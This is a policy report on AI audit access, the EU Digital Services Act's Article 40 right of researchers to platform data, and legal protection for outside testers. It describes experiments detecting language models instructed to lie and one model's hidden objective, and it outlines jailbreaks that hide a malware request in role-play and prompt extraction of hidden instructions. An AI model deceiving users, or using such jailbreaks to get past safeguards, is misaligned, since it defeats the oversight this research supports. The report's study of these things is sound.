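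Goyal and colleagues cite two later experiments that compared levels of access directly, with rather different results. In one, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. In the other, lie detectors with white-box access did only slightly better than black-box ones.

### When data or computing power can replace access

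Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together to see how far more of one could make up for less of another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts a probe received, and computing power by the probe's number of adjustable parameters. Access began with the model's output and extended step by step into its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculations. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

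In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and gave each probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, but deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3. An auditor can estimate the fairness gap from the model's outputs alone because it is the difference between two averages of those outputs.

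Access mattered much more when the probe had to detect cheating, in which the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different query. The substitute query was close to the original, and the model had similar confidence on it but reached the opposite decision. The researchers scored each probe on how well it separated altered responses from honest ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

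Probes given only the model's decisions scored about 0.5, whether they had one query per model or 1,400. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first one by 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per model.

A developer that falsifies answers might also falsify the internal signals, though Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder. For a product already on sale, an auditor can also send the same queries through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, a check the experiment did not include.

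The third task was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models said whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. One of them told a user that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional food. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The largest probes achieved these average scores:

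| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Further layers added little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

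How far extra data could make up for less access varied by model. For Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.88, while 100 transcripts with a hidden layer scored 0.85. For Google's Gemma, both scored 0.93. For Alibaba's Qwen, the transcripts with a hidden layer scored much higher, at 0.98 to 0.88. A legislature that based its access rule on tests of a single model could easily get the rule wrong for others.

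The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model gave a wrong answer to a technical question asked by a user who had stated a harmful purpose. The probes for two of the three models tested did no better than guessing on these lies. More training data made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse on average, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the old kind. This is a serious problem for real audits, because auditors do not know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

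The study supports choosing an auditor's access, data and computing power together, based on the question the audit must answer. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule to a hiring tool needs complete results for each position more than access to the model's internals. To check whether a developer is reporting its model's answers honestly, the auditor needs the internals or a second source of answers.

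The study provides less evidence about frontier audits, because its fairness and cheating tasks used tiny models and none of its tasks tested fine-tuning, white-box attacks, or access to training data and internal documents. These are central to Casper and colleagues' argument, so the modest gains from deeper access in some of the study's tasks do not refute it.

### Protecting the company's secrets

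Companies have good reason to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without restricting access to the underlying files. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Their report came out of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and reflects the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The report rates the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high, and treats the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall. Queries are among the safest, but even they get a high rating for the risk of helping people get past safeguards. These ratings are expert judgments rather than measured rates of harm, and the report does not define how much access is sufficient.

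**On-site review** allows the deepest access. Auditors work in a secure room at the developer's premises, where they can examine the weights without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries and sends them into nuclear facilities.

**Controlled remote environments** let auditors work off-site. The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the result. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones.

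Audit results can reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out parts of a commercial model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights may be safe to share, but some combinations of weights and internal signals could let an outsider reconstruct the model. Since a fixed list of forbidden items cannot cover every case, they suggest letting developers challenge individual requests and having someone adjudicate the disputes.

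Vetting covers the auditor's staff and computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening people, giving each account only the access its user needs, and making accounts expire automatically. Confidentiality terms can forbid auditors to use what they learn to build a competing model, and require them to destroy data after the audit and report any breach. The RUSI report makes developers responsible for the technical controls, but assigns nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to both developers and auditors.

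Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level that developers already accept from employees, who often move to competitors. The comparison is reasonable for an auditor who works with one company, but Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. This risk is hard to avoid because few firms are qualified to do audits.

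### How safeguards can obstruct an audit

A reluctant company can use each of these protections to frustrate the auditor, and a statute can anticipate the most likely methods.

| Safeguard | How a company can misuse it | What a statute can require |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Allowing too few days, or banning notes | A minimum period, and a sealed copy of the evidence for the regulator |
| Remote environment | Leaving out tools or setting low query limits | Enough capacity for the auditor's own code and planned sample |
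| Vetting | Delaying approval or rejecting known critics | Published criteria, a deadline and a decision by an outside body |
| Need-to-know limits | Deciding that the auditor does not need awkward records | Written reasons for every refusal |
| Monitoring of sessions | Learning the auditor's private tests | A frozen copy of the model, and logs that only a separate security team can read |
| Confidentiality terms | Suppressing bad findings | A short list of grounds for redaction, and a right to tell the regulator everything |

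Monitoring is the hardest of these to get right. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing evaluators' sessions and query patterns, which could reveal an attempt to copy the model. But the same records show the developer what the auditor is testing. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer can then change the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Freezing a copy of the model before the audit begins prevents this for the current audit, and the auditor can write new tests for the next one.

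Disputes will still arise, so a right of access needs a procedure for settling them. The auditor could first state in writing what access it wants and which question that access would answer. The company would then have, say, five working days to provide the access, offer an equivalent or refuse with reasons. The auditor would log each refusal and attach the log to its report. Either side could appeal to the regulator, whose technical staff would hear any security concerns in private and decide within another ten working days.

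Suppose an auditor asks to fine-tune a new model to find out how much it could help with cyberattacks. The company refuses because anyone who stole the account could use a model without safeguards. The regulator could order the company to provide an isolated copy on site and delete it afterward, which would let the auditor run the test while protecting the model. If the company instead offers 10,000 more queries to the ordinary product, the regulator should reject the offer, because the model's refusals would not show what it could do without safeguards. The same offer might be adequate for an audit of a fairness gap.

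If the company still withholds the access, the auditor should not be able to report a clean result on that question. California's AB 1405 requires disclosure of gaps, but a vague sentence near the end of a report could satisfy it. A stronger rule would require the report to list each unanswered question beside the main finding, and would make defying the regulator's decision a separate violation.

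Deadlines matter most in yearly audits, where delay uses up the auditor's time without harming the company. When a release has to wait for the auditor, the company has its own reason to settle disputes quickly. Even then, the minimum period should start only when the auditor has working access, so that delays in setting up access do not use it up.

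## Opening systems and data to independent researchers

Independent researchers, unlike appointed auditors, usually have no right of access to a system, so they must study it from outside or ask the company for help. The main exception is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, which lets researchers obtain data from the largest services even if the companies would rather not share it. The part of this right covering public data has led to a fine, but the part covering internal data had produced very little by September 2026.

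### What outsiders find

An appointed auditor usually checks a company against a list of duties and can miss a harm that is not on the list. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives face recognition as an example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial products, but its early tests did not measure whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured this in *Gender Shades*, using only the interface that vendors offered to customers. The products were much less accurate for darker-skinned women, and several vendors later improved them.

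Auditors can also get used to a procedure that the company has learned to satisfy. Several audits of the German payments company Wirecard missed that its business was a fraud, which investigative journalists eventually exposed. The Northeastern team checked pymetrics' hiring tests before launch, but adverse impact in some positions was found only when independent researchers analyzed data from real applications.

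These cases are well known because the outsiders succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often uninvited research finds a serious fault. They are still a good reason to have both kinds of scrutiny, since an outsider can ask a question that neither the company nor the legislature thought of.

### Four ways to study a system from outside

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice could use any of four common methods without the company's help.

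| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts, or "sock puppets" | Opens accounts registered to a 15-year-old and follows a script | Invented users may not behave like real teenagers |
| Scraping | Uses software to collect chats that people have posted publicly | People post only some of their chats, often the strangest ones |
| Data donation | Asks teenagers to hand over their own chat histories | Volunteers may differ from other users |
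| Structured queries | Sends the same questions thousands of times, changing only the stated age | The version for programmers may lack the public product's filters |

Structured queries are the best of these for isolating a cause. If the chatbot gives harmful advice in 40 of 1,000 conversations with a user who claims to be 15, and in 42 of 1,000 with one who claims to be 30, the user's stated age probably doesn't affect its advice. But the researcher wrote the questions, so the 4% rate may be far from what teenagers experience.

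Donated histories are real conversations, but they can badly misstate how common such advice is, because users who received it may be more likely to donate. If 2% of teenage users have received such advice, and those users are three times as likely as others to donate, about 5.8% of donors will have received it. That is nearly three times the true share, and collecting more donations in the same way would not correct the error.

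Companies can also block most of these methods. Hartmann and colleagues note that scraping and test accounts often violate a platform's terms of service, and that platforms can raise the price of structured queries or stop offering them. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had to abandon a study of Instagram that relied on donated data after Facebook objected. Even when all four methods work, the researcher needs the company's own records to learn how many teenagers received dangerous advice or whether the company knew.

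### Which services Article 40 covers

Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which means they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. About 25 services had that status by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a conference speech by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

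On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would count as a very large search engine, the newest designation of interest to AI researchers. The extra duties would apply by January 2027. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not yet decided this. The researcher studying dieting advice might therefore be entitled to data about answers that cite websites, but face a dispute over data about all the others.

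### Asking for public data

Researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12). They might ask for a searchable library of posts or an interface that lets their software collect posts. Both academics and researchers at nonprofits can use this route without being vetted first. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that the regulator cannot apply on their behalf.

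Platforms handle applications for public data themselves, so researchers get access quickly only if the company cooperates. Weller reported that platforms disagree about which data count as public, use very different application forms and do not always reply. For a chatbot, the public route probably offers little beyond what a researcher can see by using the product, because most conversations are private.

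### Applying for non-public data

A researcher who needs internal data must become a *vetted researcher*, a status that covers only one project. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the act, decides whether to grant it. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, handles most applications because most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need the requested data for the requested period. The project must help people understand *systemic risks* in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's well-being, or assess what platforms do about them. Applicants must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

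The procedure has five main steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in the platform's home country or to the one in their own. A study of three platforms needs three applications.
2. A coordinator in the researcher's own country can give an initial assessment, but the platform's home coordinator makes the decision, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*
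3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a *reasoned request*, which is a formal demand for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. The coordinator then has another 15 days to decide, and the two sides can also try mediation.
5. The researcher signs an access agreement and receives the data, either through a software interface or inside a secure computing environment that the data cannot leave.

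Article 40(5) allows a platform to seek changes to a data request on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to meet the researcher's need, so it cannot simply refuse. According to the law firm Matheson, a company that thinks the researcher should get nothing may have to appeal quickly against the request itself under Irish broadcasting law.

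This is a better procedure for settling disputes than anything in the Illinois audit law, which names nobody to decide what an auditor may see. The procedure's weakness is that researchers have to describe data they have never seen. The Commission's detailed rules for Article 40, issued as a *delegated act*, are meant to help by requiring platforms to publish information about the datasets they hold. According to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, platforms must also supply documentation with the data, such as descriptions of its structure and logs of changes. Weller called the data catalogues that platforms have published so far underdeveloped and "highly superficial".

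### The first year of applications

The delegated act took effect on October 29, 2025, according to UKE's *Delegated Act on Data Access for Researchers Enters into Force*. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who had spent 18 months in a pilot project with regulators, warned that significant practical barriers remained.

One team's application failed even though two of its members had taken part in such a pilot. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the team's request for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted posts that TikTok's own research interface did not reliably supply, along with internal data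 such as user reports and moderation guidelines.

The Irish coordinator refused the application on February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later, the period the delegated act allows. The application had failed five of the seven conditions. The team worked full time at universities but had not proved their affiliation with a research organization, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also said too little about their commercial independence, their data security, why they needed the data, and how they would publish without exposing personal information.

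Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they wrote something like a grant application when the regulator needed a legal file that could survive a challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should do better.

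Other applicants were also waiting. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly about social media. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained access by then. In mid-September, Weller said that coordinators still had not approved any of the applications for non-public data.

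Vermeulen and Lemoine had written earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The two accounts could both be true if AlgorithmWatch had applied but had not yet been approved. Either way, researchers had gained access to very little internal data after nearly a year of applications.

Some of the delay comes from a new procedure and from the concentration of work in Ireland. But the design also causes delay, because every project has to prove everything from the beginning. A regulator could instead certify a university's security and legal arrangements once, for perhaps three years, and then judge each new project only on its purpose and the data it needs. This would particularly help smaller institutions, which may have no specialist lawyers to prepare each file.

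For ChatGPT, an application filed in the first week of January 2027 would reach the 80-day mark around the end of April. Any dispute over trade secrets would add several weeks, and by then OpenAI might have replaced the model the researcher wanted to study.

### The fine against X

The Commission enforces researchers' access rights. On December 5, 2025, it fined the social media company X €120 million in the first DSA decision finding that a company had broken the rules. Two of the breaches concerned the blue checkmarks X sells to users and its advertising archive, which was hard to access (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

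X's third breach concerned researchers' access to public data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's procedure for requesting access was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days to address the problems with its advertising archive and researcher access.

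X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US government applied to support them on September 24, 2026 (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The US objections concern the Commission's power over American companies and Musk's personal liability, so the court could annul the fine without ruling on what researchers may see. The Commission said the next day that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

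The decision shows that a company can be fined for obstructing researchers' access, at least to public data. However, the investigation took two years, which is too long for anyone studying a current election or a chatbot that changes every few months. Researchers would get access sooner if the regulator could order it temporarily while the main investigation continues.

### The gap in the AI Act

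In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues compared the DSA with the EU's AI Act and found no equivalent of Article 40 in the AI Act. For some systems, the AI Act lets outside certifiers, called *notified bodies*, examine training data and test the model themselves. But companies that sell stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, can generally assess their own compliance. Public authorities can demand documents and data about such systems, but researchers and civil society groups have no comparable right.

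Investigators who obtained unusually deep access to the model Rotterdam used to detect welfare fraud found that it was biased against immigrants. As Hartmann and colleagues read the AI Act, a researcher who suspected the same problem in another city would have no right to repeat the test. They recommend adding a right to data and model access, at least for high-risk systems. They also want Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to cover investigative journalists and more civil society groups, many of which cannot meet its definition of a research organization.

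The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the duties on high-risk systems, appear to have left this gap open. The right of researchers to access ChatGPT that Vermeulen and Lemoine described that September came entirely from the DSA. ChatGPT's designation therefore narrows the gap for one very popular product, but not for hiring tools or welfare systems, which will never have 45 million monthly users however much they harm the people they assess.

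The importance of the decision would be a better trigger for those systems. A right to study high-risk systems could start with modest access, such as yearly results for each demographic group and a supervised way to run test cases. Researchers studying discrimination would need this far more than the model's weights.

### When companies open their systems voluntarily

Where no law requires access, researchers depend on programs that companies design and can close. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce report, with Boutopoulou as lead author, found significant barriers to research on online harms, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media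 data*. Programs that stay open can also have flaws. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research interface as incomplete and buggy.

AI companies have made some similar arrangements, and two from earlier sections are useful comparisons with Article 40.

| | Pymetrics' hiring data | OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack | Non-public data under Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Researchers with whom the company made an agreement | Three researchers whom OpenAI let in | Anyone who meets the seven conditions |
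| Company's control over publication | No power to edit or veto | Could redact non-public information | No general veto, but confidentiality terms apply |
| Who controls future access | The company | The company | The regulator |

A company that gives up control over publication, as pymetrics did, can still punish criticism by declining the next request for access. Under Article 40(10), by contrast, only the coordinator can end a vetted researcher's access, and only after an investigation and after letting the researcher respond.

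Voluntary programs still have advantages. They can start within weeks, cover companies of any size, and provide deeper access than a legislature would be willing to require. A company could make its program more credible by publishing the entry criteria, giving up any veto over findings, and promising access for a fixed period even if it dislikes the results. Free queries for researchers also help, but they only make outside testing cheaper and don't give researchers access to the company's records.

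### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Platforms resisted Article 40 partly by arguing that their data were too sensitive to share with researchers, who might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data. That argument is fair for public posts but weaker for private chatbot conversations, in which people describe their illnesses, relationships and crimes.

Applicants under Article 40 must plan how they will store and protect the data, and Weller said they must meet the international security standards ISO 27001 and 27002. Removing names from chat logs is not enough to protect privacy, because people identify themselves through what they write. In the dieting study, the company could instead supply counts of flagged conversations for each age group. Because the company's own software would do the flagging, the researcher should also read a random sample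 of a few hundred conversations in a secure environment to see what the software missed.

The strictest protections make findings harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that researchers may be unable to share the data with anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting reviewers rerun the analysis in the secure environment the researchers used.

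When a company objects to sharing data because it contains trade secrets, the most useful safeguard is the company's duty to propose an alternative. If TikTok considered its moderation guidelines too valuable to hand over, it could offer to let researchers read them on its premises, and the coordinator would have to decide whether that was sufficient for the study. A law that copied the trade-secret exception without this duty would give companies an easy way to refuse.

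The conditions on funding and commercial independence are meant to prevent misuse by, for example, a company that wants a rival's data or a political consultancy that wants to profile voters. AI research carries a further risk, because a study of how to defeat a model's safeguards can help criminals defeat them too. Researchers can give the company a short, fixed period to correct the fault before they publish, as the Northeastern team did when it gave pymetrics 30 days. If the company could extend that period indefinitely, it could block publication.

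These safeguards should also vary with the data. A student who wants yearly totals should not need the same security as a team reading private chats. Article 40 already makes a similar distinction by leaving public data outside the vetting procedure. Anonymous totals from internal records could have their own light procedure, which would leave the coordinators more time for requests that could hurt someone.

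## Protecting researchers, auditors and employees from lawsuits and retaliation

Researchers who cannot get a company's data can still test its product without permission, but the company may then sue them or close their accounts. Deborah Raji told Stanford HAI in 2021 that some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data. Employees who tell outsiders about a fault risk losing their jobs.

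### Four threats to an uninvited tester

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to write malware and it refuses, but it complies when she hides the same request inside a role-play. A prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse is called a *jailbreak*. The company closes her account, and she opens another to finish the study.

| Threat | What the company could argue | What limits the threat |
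|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | She agreed to terms that forbid bypassing safeguards | The company can waive the terms |
| Computer-misuse law | She used the system without authorization | Two court rulings have narrowed the main federal law |
| Copyright law | She bypassed a lock on copyrighted software | The Copyright Office thinks the law probably does not apply |
| Account suspension | It needs no argument, because it controls the accounts | Only the company's own appeals process, if it has one |

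*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of most leading AI companies prohibited this kind of research. It reported that some researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the best-documented case, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly banned him without refunding his subscriptions.

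Most of their other evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who never started a study. The researchers they spoke to said they had chosen milder subjects to avoid trouble. Losing an account can also end a researcher's unrelated projects, so suspension may deter more people than the remote chance of a lawsuit.

### What two court cases settled

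The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorization or "exceed authorized access". It allows criminal charges and civil suits.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics asked a federal court whether they could be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for creating fictitious accounts on job sites, whose terms banned false information, to look for discrimination. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, also worked on the Northeastern audit of pymetrics. In March 2020 the court held that merely breaking a website's terms in this way was not a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer risked prosecution. The decision does not bind other courts, and the judge noted that breaking the terms could still have civil consequences under other laws.

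The Supreme Court interpreted the same phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The court ruled 6–3 that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the act. It held that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The court left open whether a contract or policy can put information off limits, or only a technical barrier can.

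Under this reading, the researcher with the role-play prompt is probably safe while she uses her first account, because she had permission to use the service, even if the company dislikes how she used it. Her second account is riskier, since the company had withdrawn that permission. Her position would also be weaker if her prompt revealed the model's hidden instructions, which the company could claim were off limits. Neither court case involved an AI system.

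CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department announced four years ago that it would no longer seek charges under the act for good-faith security research. But this policy does not stop companies from suing. Its definition of good-faith research centers on security flaws, so the policy might not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives biased advice.

### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

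Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions after a recommendation from the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

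In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing an exemption for this research, although it considered the research valuable and unlikely to infringe copyright. It concluded that Section 1201 probably does not apply. It reasoned that a jailbreak prompt passes through the system like any other prompt, and that the filters do not work as a lock because an almost endless variety of prompts get past them. Opening a new account with valid credentials does not count as bypassing a lock either. The office saw researchers' real difficulty as companies running these systems on their own servers and deciding who may use them. An exemption would not change that, and might wrongly imply that research outside its terms was illegal.

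The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, agreed with the Copyright Office about new accounts but disagreed about some jailbreaks. It thought that using a prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions would violate Section 1201, and it supported an exemption. A researcher who does this cannot be sure she is acting legally, especially because the Copyright Office's opinion does not bind courts.

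The office also criticized Longpre and colleagues for giving no specific example of a study that anyone had abandoned because of Section 1201. That is a fair criticism of the copyright argument, though people who are put off a project rarely leave a record of it. There is better evidence of account suspensions, but a copyright exemption could not prevent them.

The U.S. Copyright Office invited researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 was the obstacle. It published its proposals for the next round on October 28, 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026).

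### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

A *safe harbor* shields someone from legal action if they meet stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues drafted one that AI companies could adopt without waiting for legislation. People can qualify wherever they work, because protection depends on how they behave. The safe harbor covers research into any behavior of the system, including outputs that the company's usage policy forbids.

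In return, researchers must test only the systems the company has listed and must not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must report faults promptly and, where the rules require it, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The company's promises come in two parts:

- Under the *legal safe harbor*, it agrees not to sue or threaten researchers who follow the rules. It treats their work as authorized under the anti-hacking law, gives up any Section 1201 claim and waives the terms of service that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues, the company makes known that the researcher acted in good faith.
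- Under the *technical safe harbor*, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal and restores accounts that it suspended wrongly. It may not restrict research because the results could hurt its interests.

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers could not rely on that protection when publishing findings that embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues therefore insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith.

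A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors, however it is worded, and producing certain images, such as those of child sexual abuse, can be a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, to protect such testing by statute.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system still has to get it fixed, even with legal protection. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researchers often email the developer and hear nothing more, or post the flaw on social media, where attackers can also read it.

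*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal by 34 authors to add a reporting system to the safe harbor. Researchers would fill in a standard form identifying the system, the fault, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and how often it appears. Frequency matters because a role-play that produces malware in three attempts out of ten is more urgent than one that works once in a thousand, and a screenshot cannot show the difference.

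Companies would accept anonymous reports and pay rewards for a wider range of faults than the security bugs most reward programs cover. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. It would also set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it.

The 2025 proposal puts less of the burden of proof on researchers. Under the 2024 version, researchers must be able to justify their conduct if a dispute reaches court. In the 2025 version, Longpre and Appel ask companies not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. This seems fairer because the company already has the logs and legal staff.

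Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, released part of the system, a reporting tool called FLARE-AI, on July 1, 2026. It requires six answers, offers up to 30 fields for more detail, and prepares one report for several recipients. A question at the start covers child sexual abuse material, and the tool directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the material. At launch, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly, so most researchers would still have to send the finished report themselves.

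### Who had adopted such terms by late 2026

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the safe harbor's boundaries were still unclear.

The most complete set of terms comes from HackerOne, a company that runs programs through which outsiders report security flaws to its clients. HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. Clients that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties sue them. According to HackerOne's guidance, the client cannot decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively.

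These terms cover only AI systems that the client owns or controls. A researcher who tests a bank's chatbot under the bank's safe harbor may still have no promise from the developer of the underlying model. Clients must also opt in to the AI terms, whereas new programs include HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default. The launch announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the AI terms.

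Legislators have done less to protect researchers. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not appear to include a safe harbor for testing done without the developer's permission. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data, but this does not help researchers who want to test jailbreaks.

### Whether a shield would also protect attackers

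Companies ban jailbreaks to stop criminals, who could claim to be researchers if a safe harbor existed. This is a weak objection to the legal part of the proposal, because someone who uses malware obtained through a jailbreak has broken both the law and the safe harbor's conditions, and a court can establish that afterward. HackerOne's terms likewise exclude research done for extortion. Attackers who ignore criminal law are also unlikely to care about a website's terms, so the current rules mainly restrain people who would have reported the flaws they found.

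The objection is stronger against the technical part, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the user intends. Suppose it flags 1,000 accounts in a month for seeking help with malware, and 20 belong to researchers. If the company spared everyone who claimed to be doing research, the other 980 users could avoid suspension by making the same claim. If it suspended all 1,000 and decided appeals within five working days, the researchers would lose access for about a week, and the attackers would have to fabricate convincing evidence of a study to regain theirs.

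A week's interruption could still ruin a long experiment. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could approve such projects in advance and give researchers access through the institution's account, for which the institution would be responsible. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. A company could undermine this by choosing only friendly institutions, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that a US government program that shares AI resources with researchers help select the institutions.

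Even honest research can cause problems. The Copyright Office worried that large numbers of queries could burden companies that offer free or cheap services. A cap on the number of queries would address this. Publishing findings is harder to manage because other developers may not yet have fixed the same fault. In the most dangerous cases, researchers could publish the finding and the failure rate but share the prompt only with developers.

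Brundage and colleagues support safe harbors for auditors as well as researchers, provided they follow established best practices and do not misuse sensitive information. They oppose blanket immunity, partly because it could leave nobody liable for harm within an audit's scope.

### Whistleblower rules for employees and auditors

Staff know things that no outside test would reveal, such as whether a manager suppressed a bad result. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

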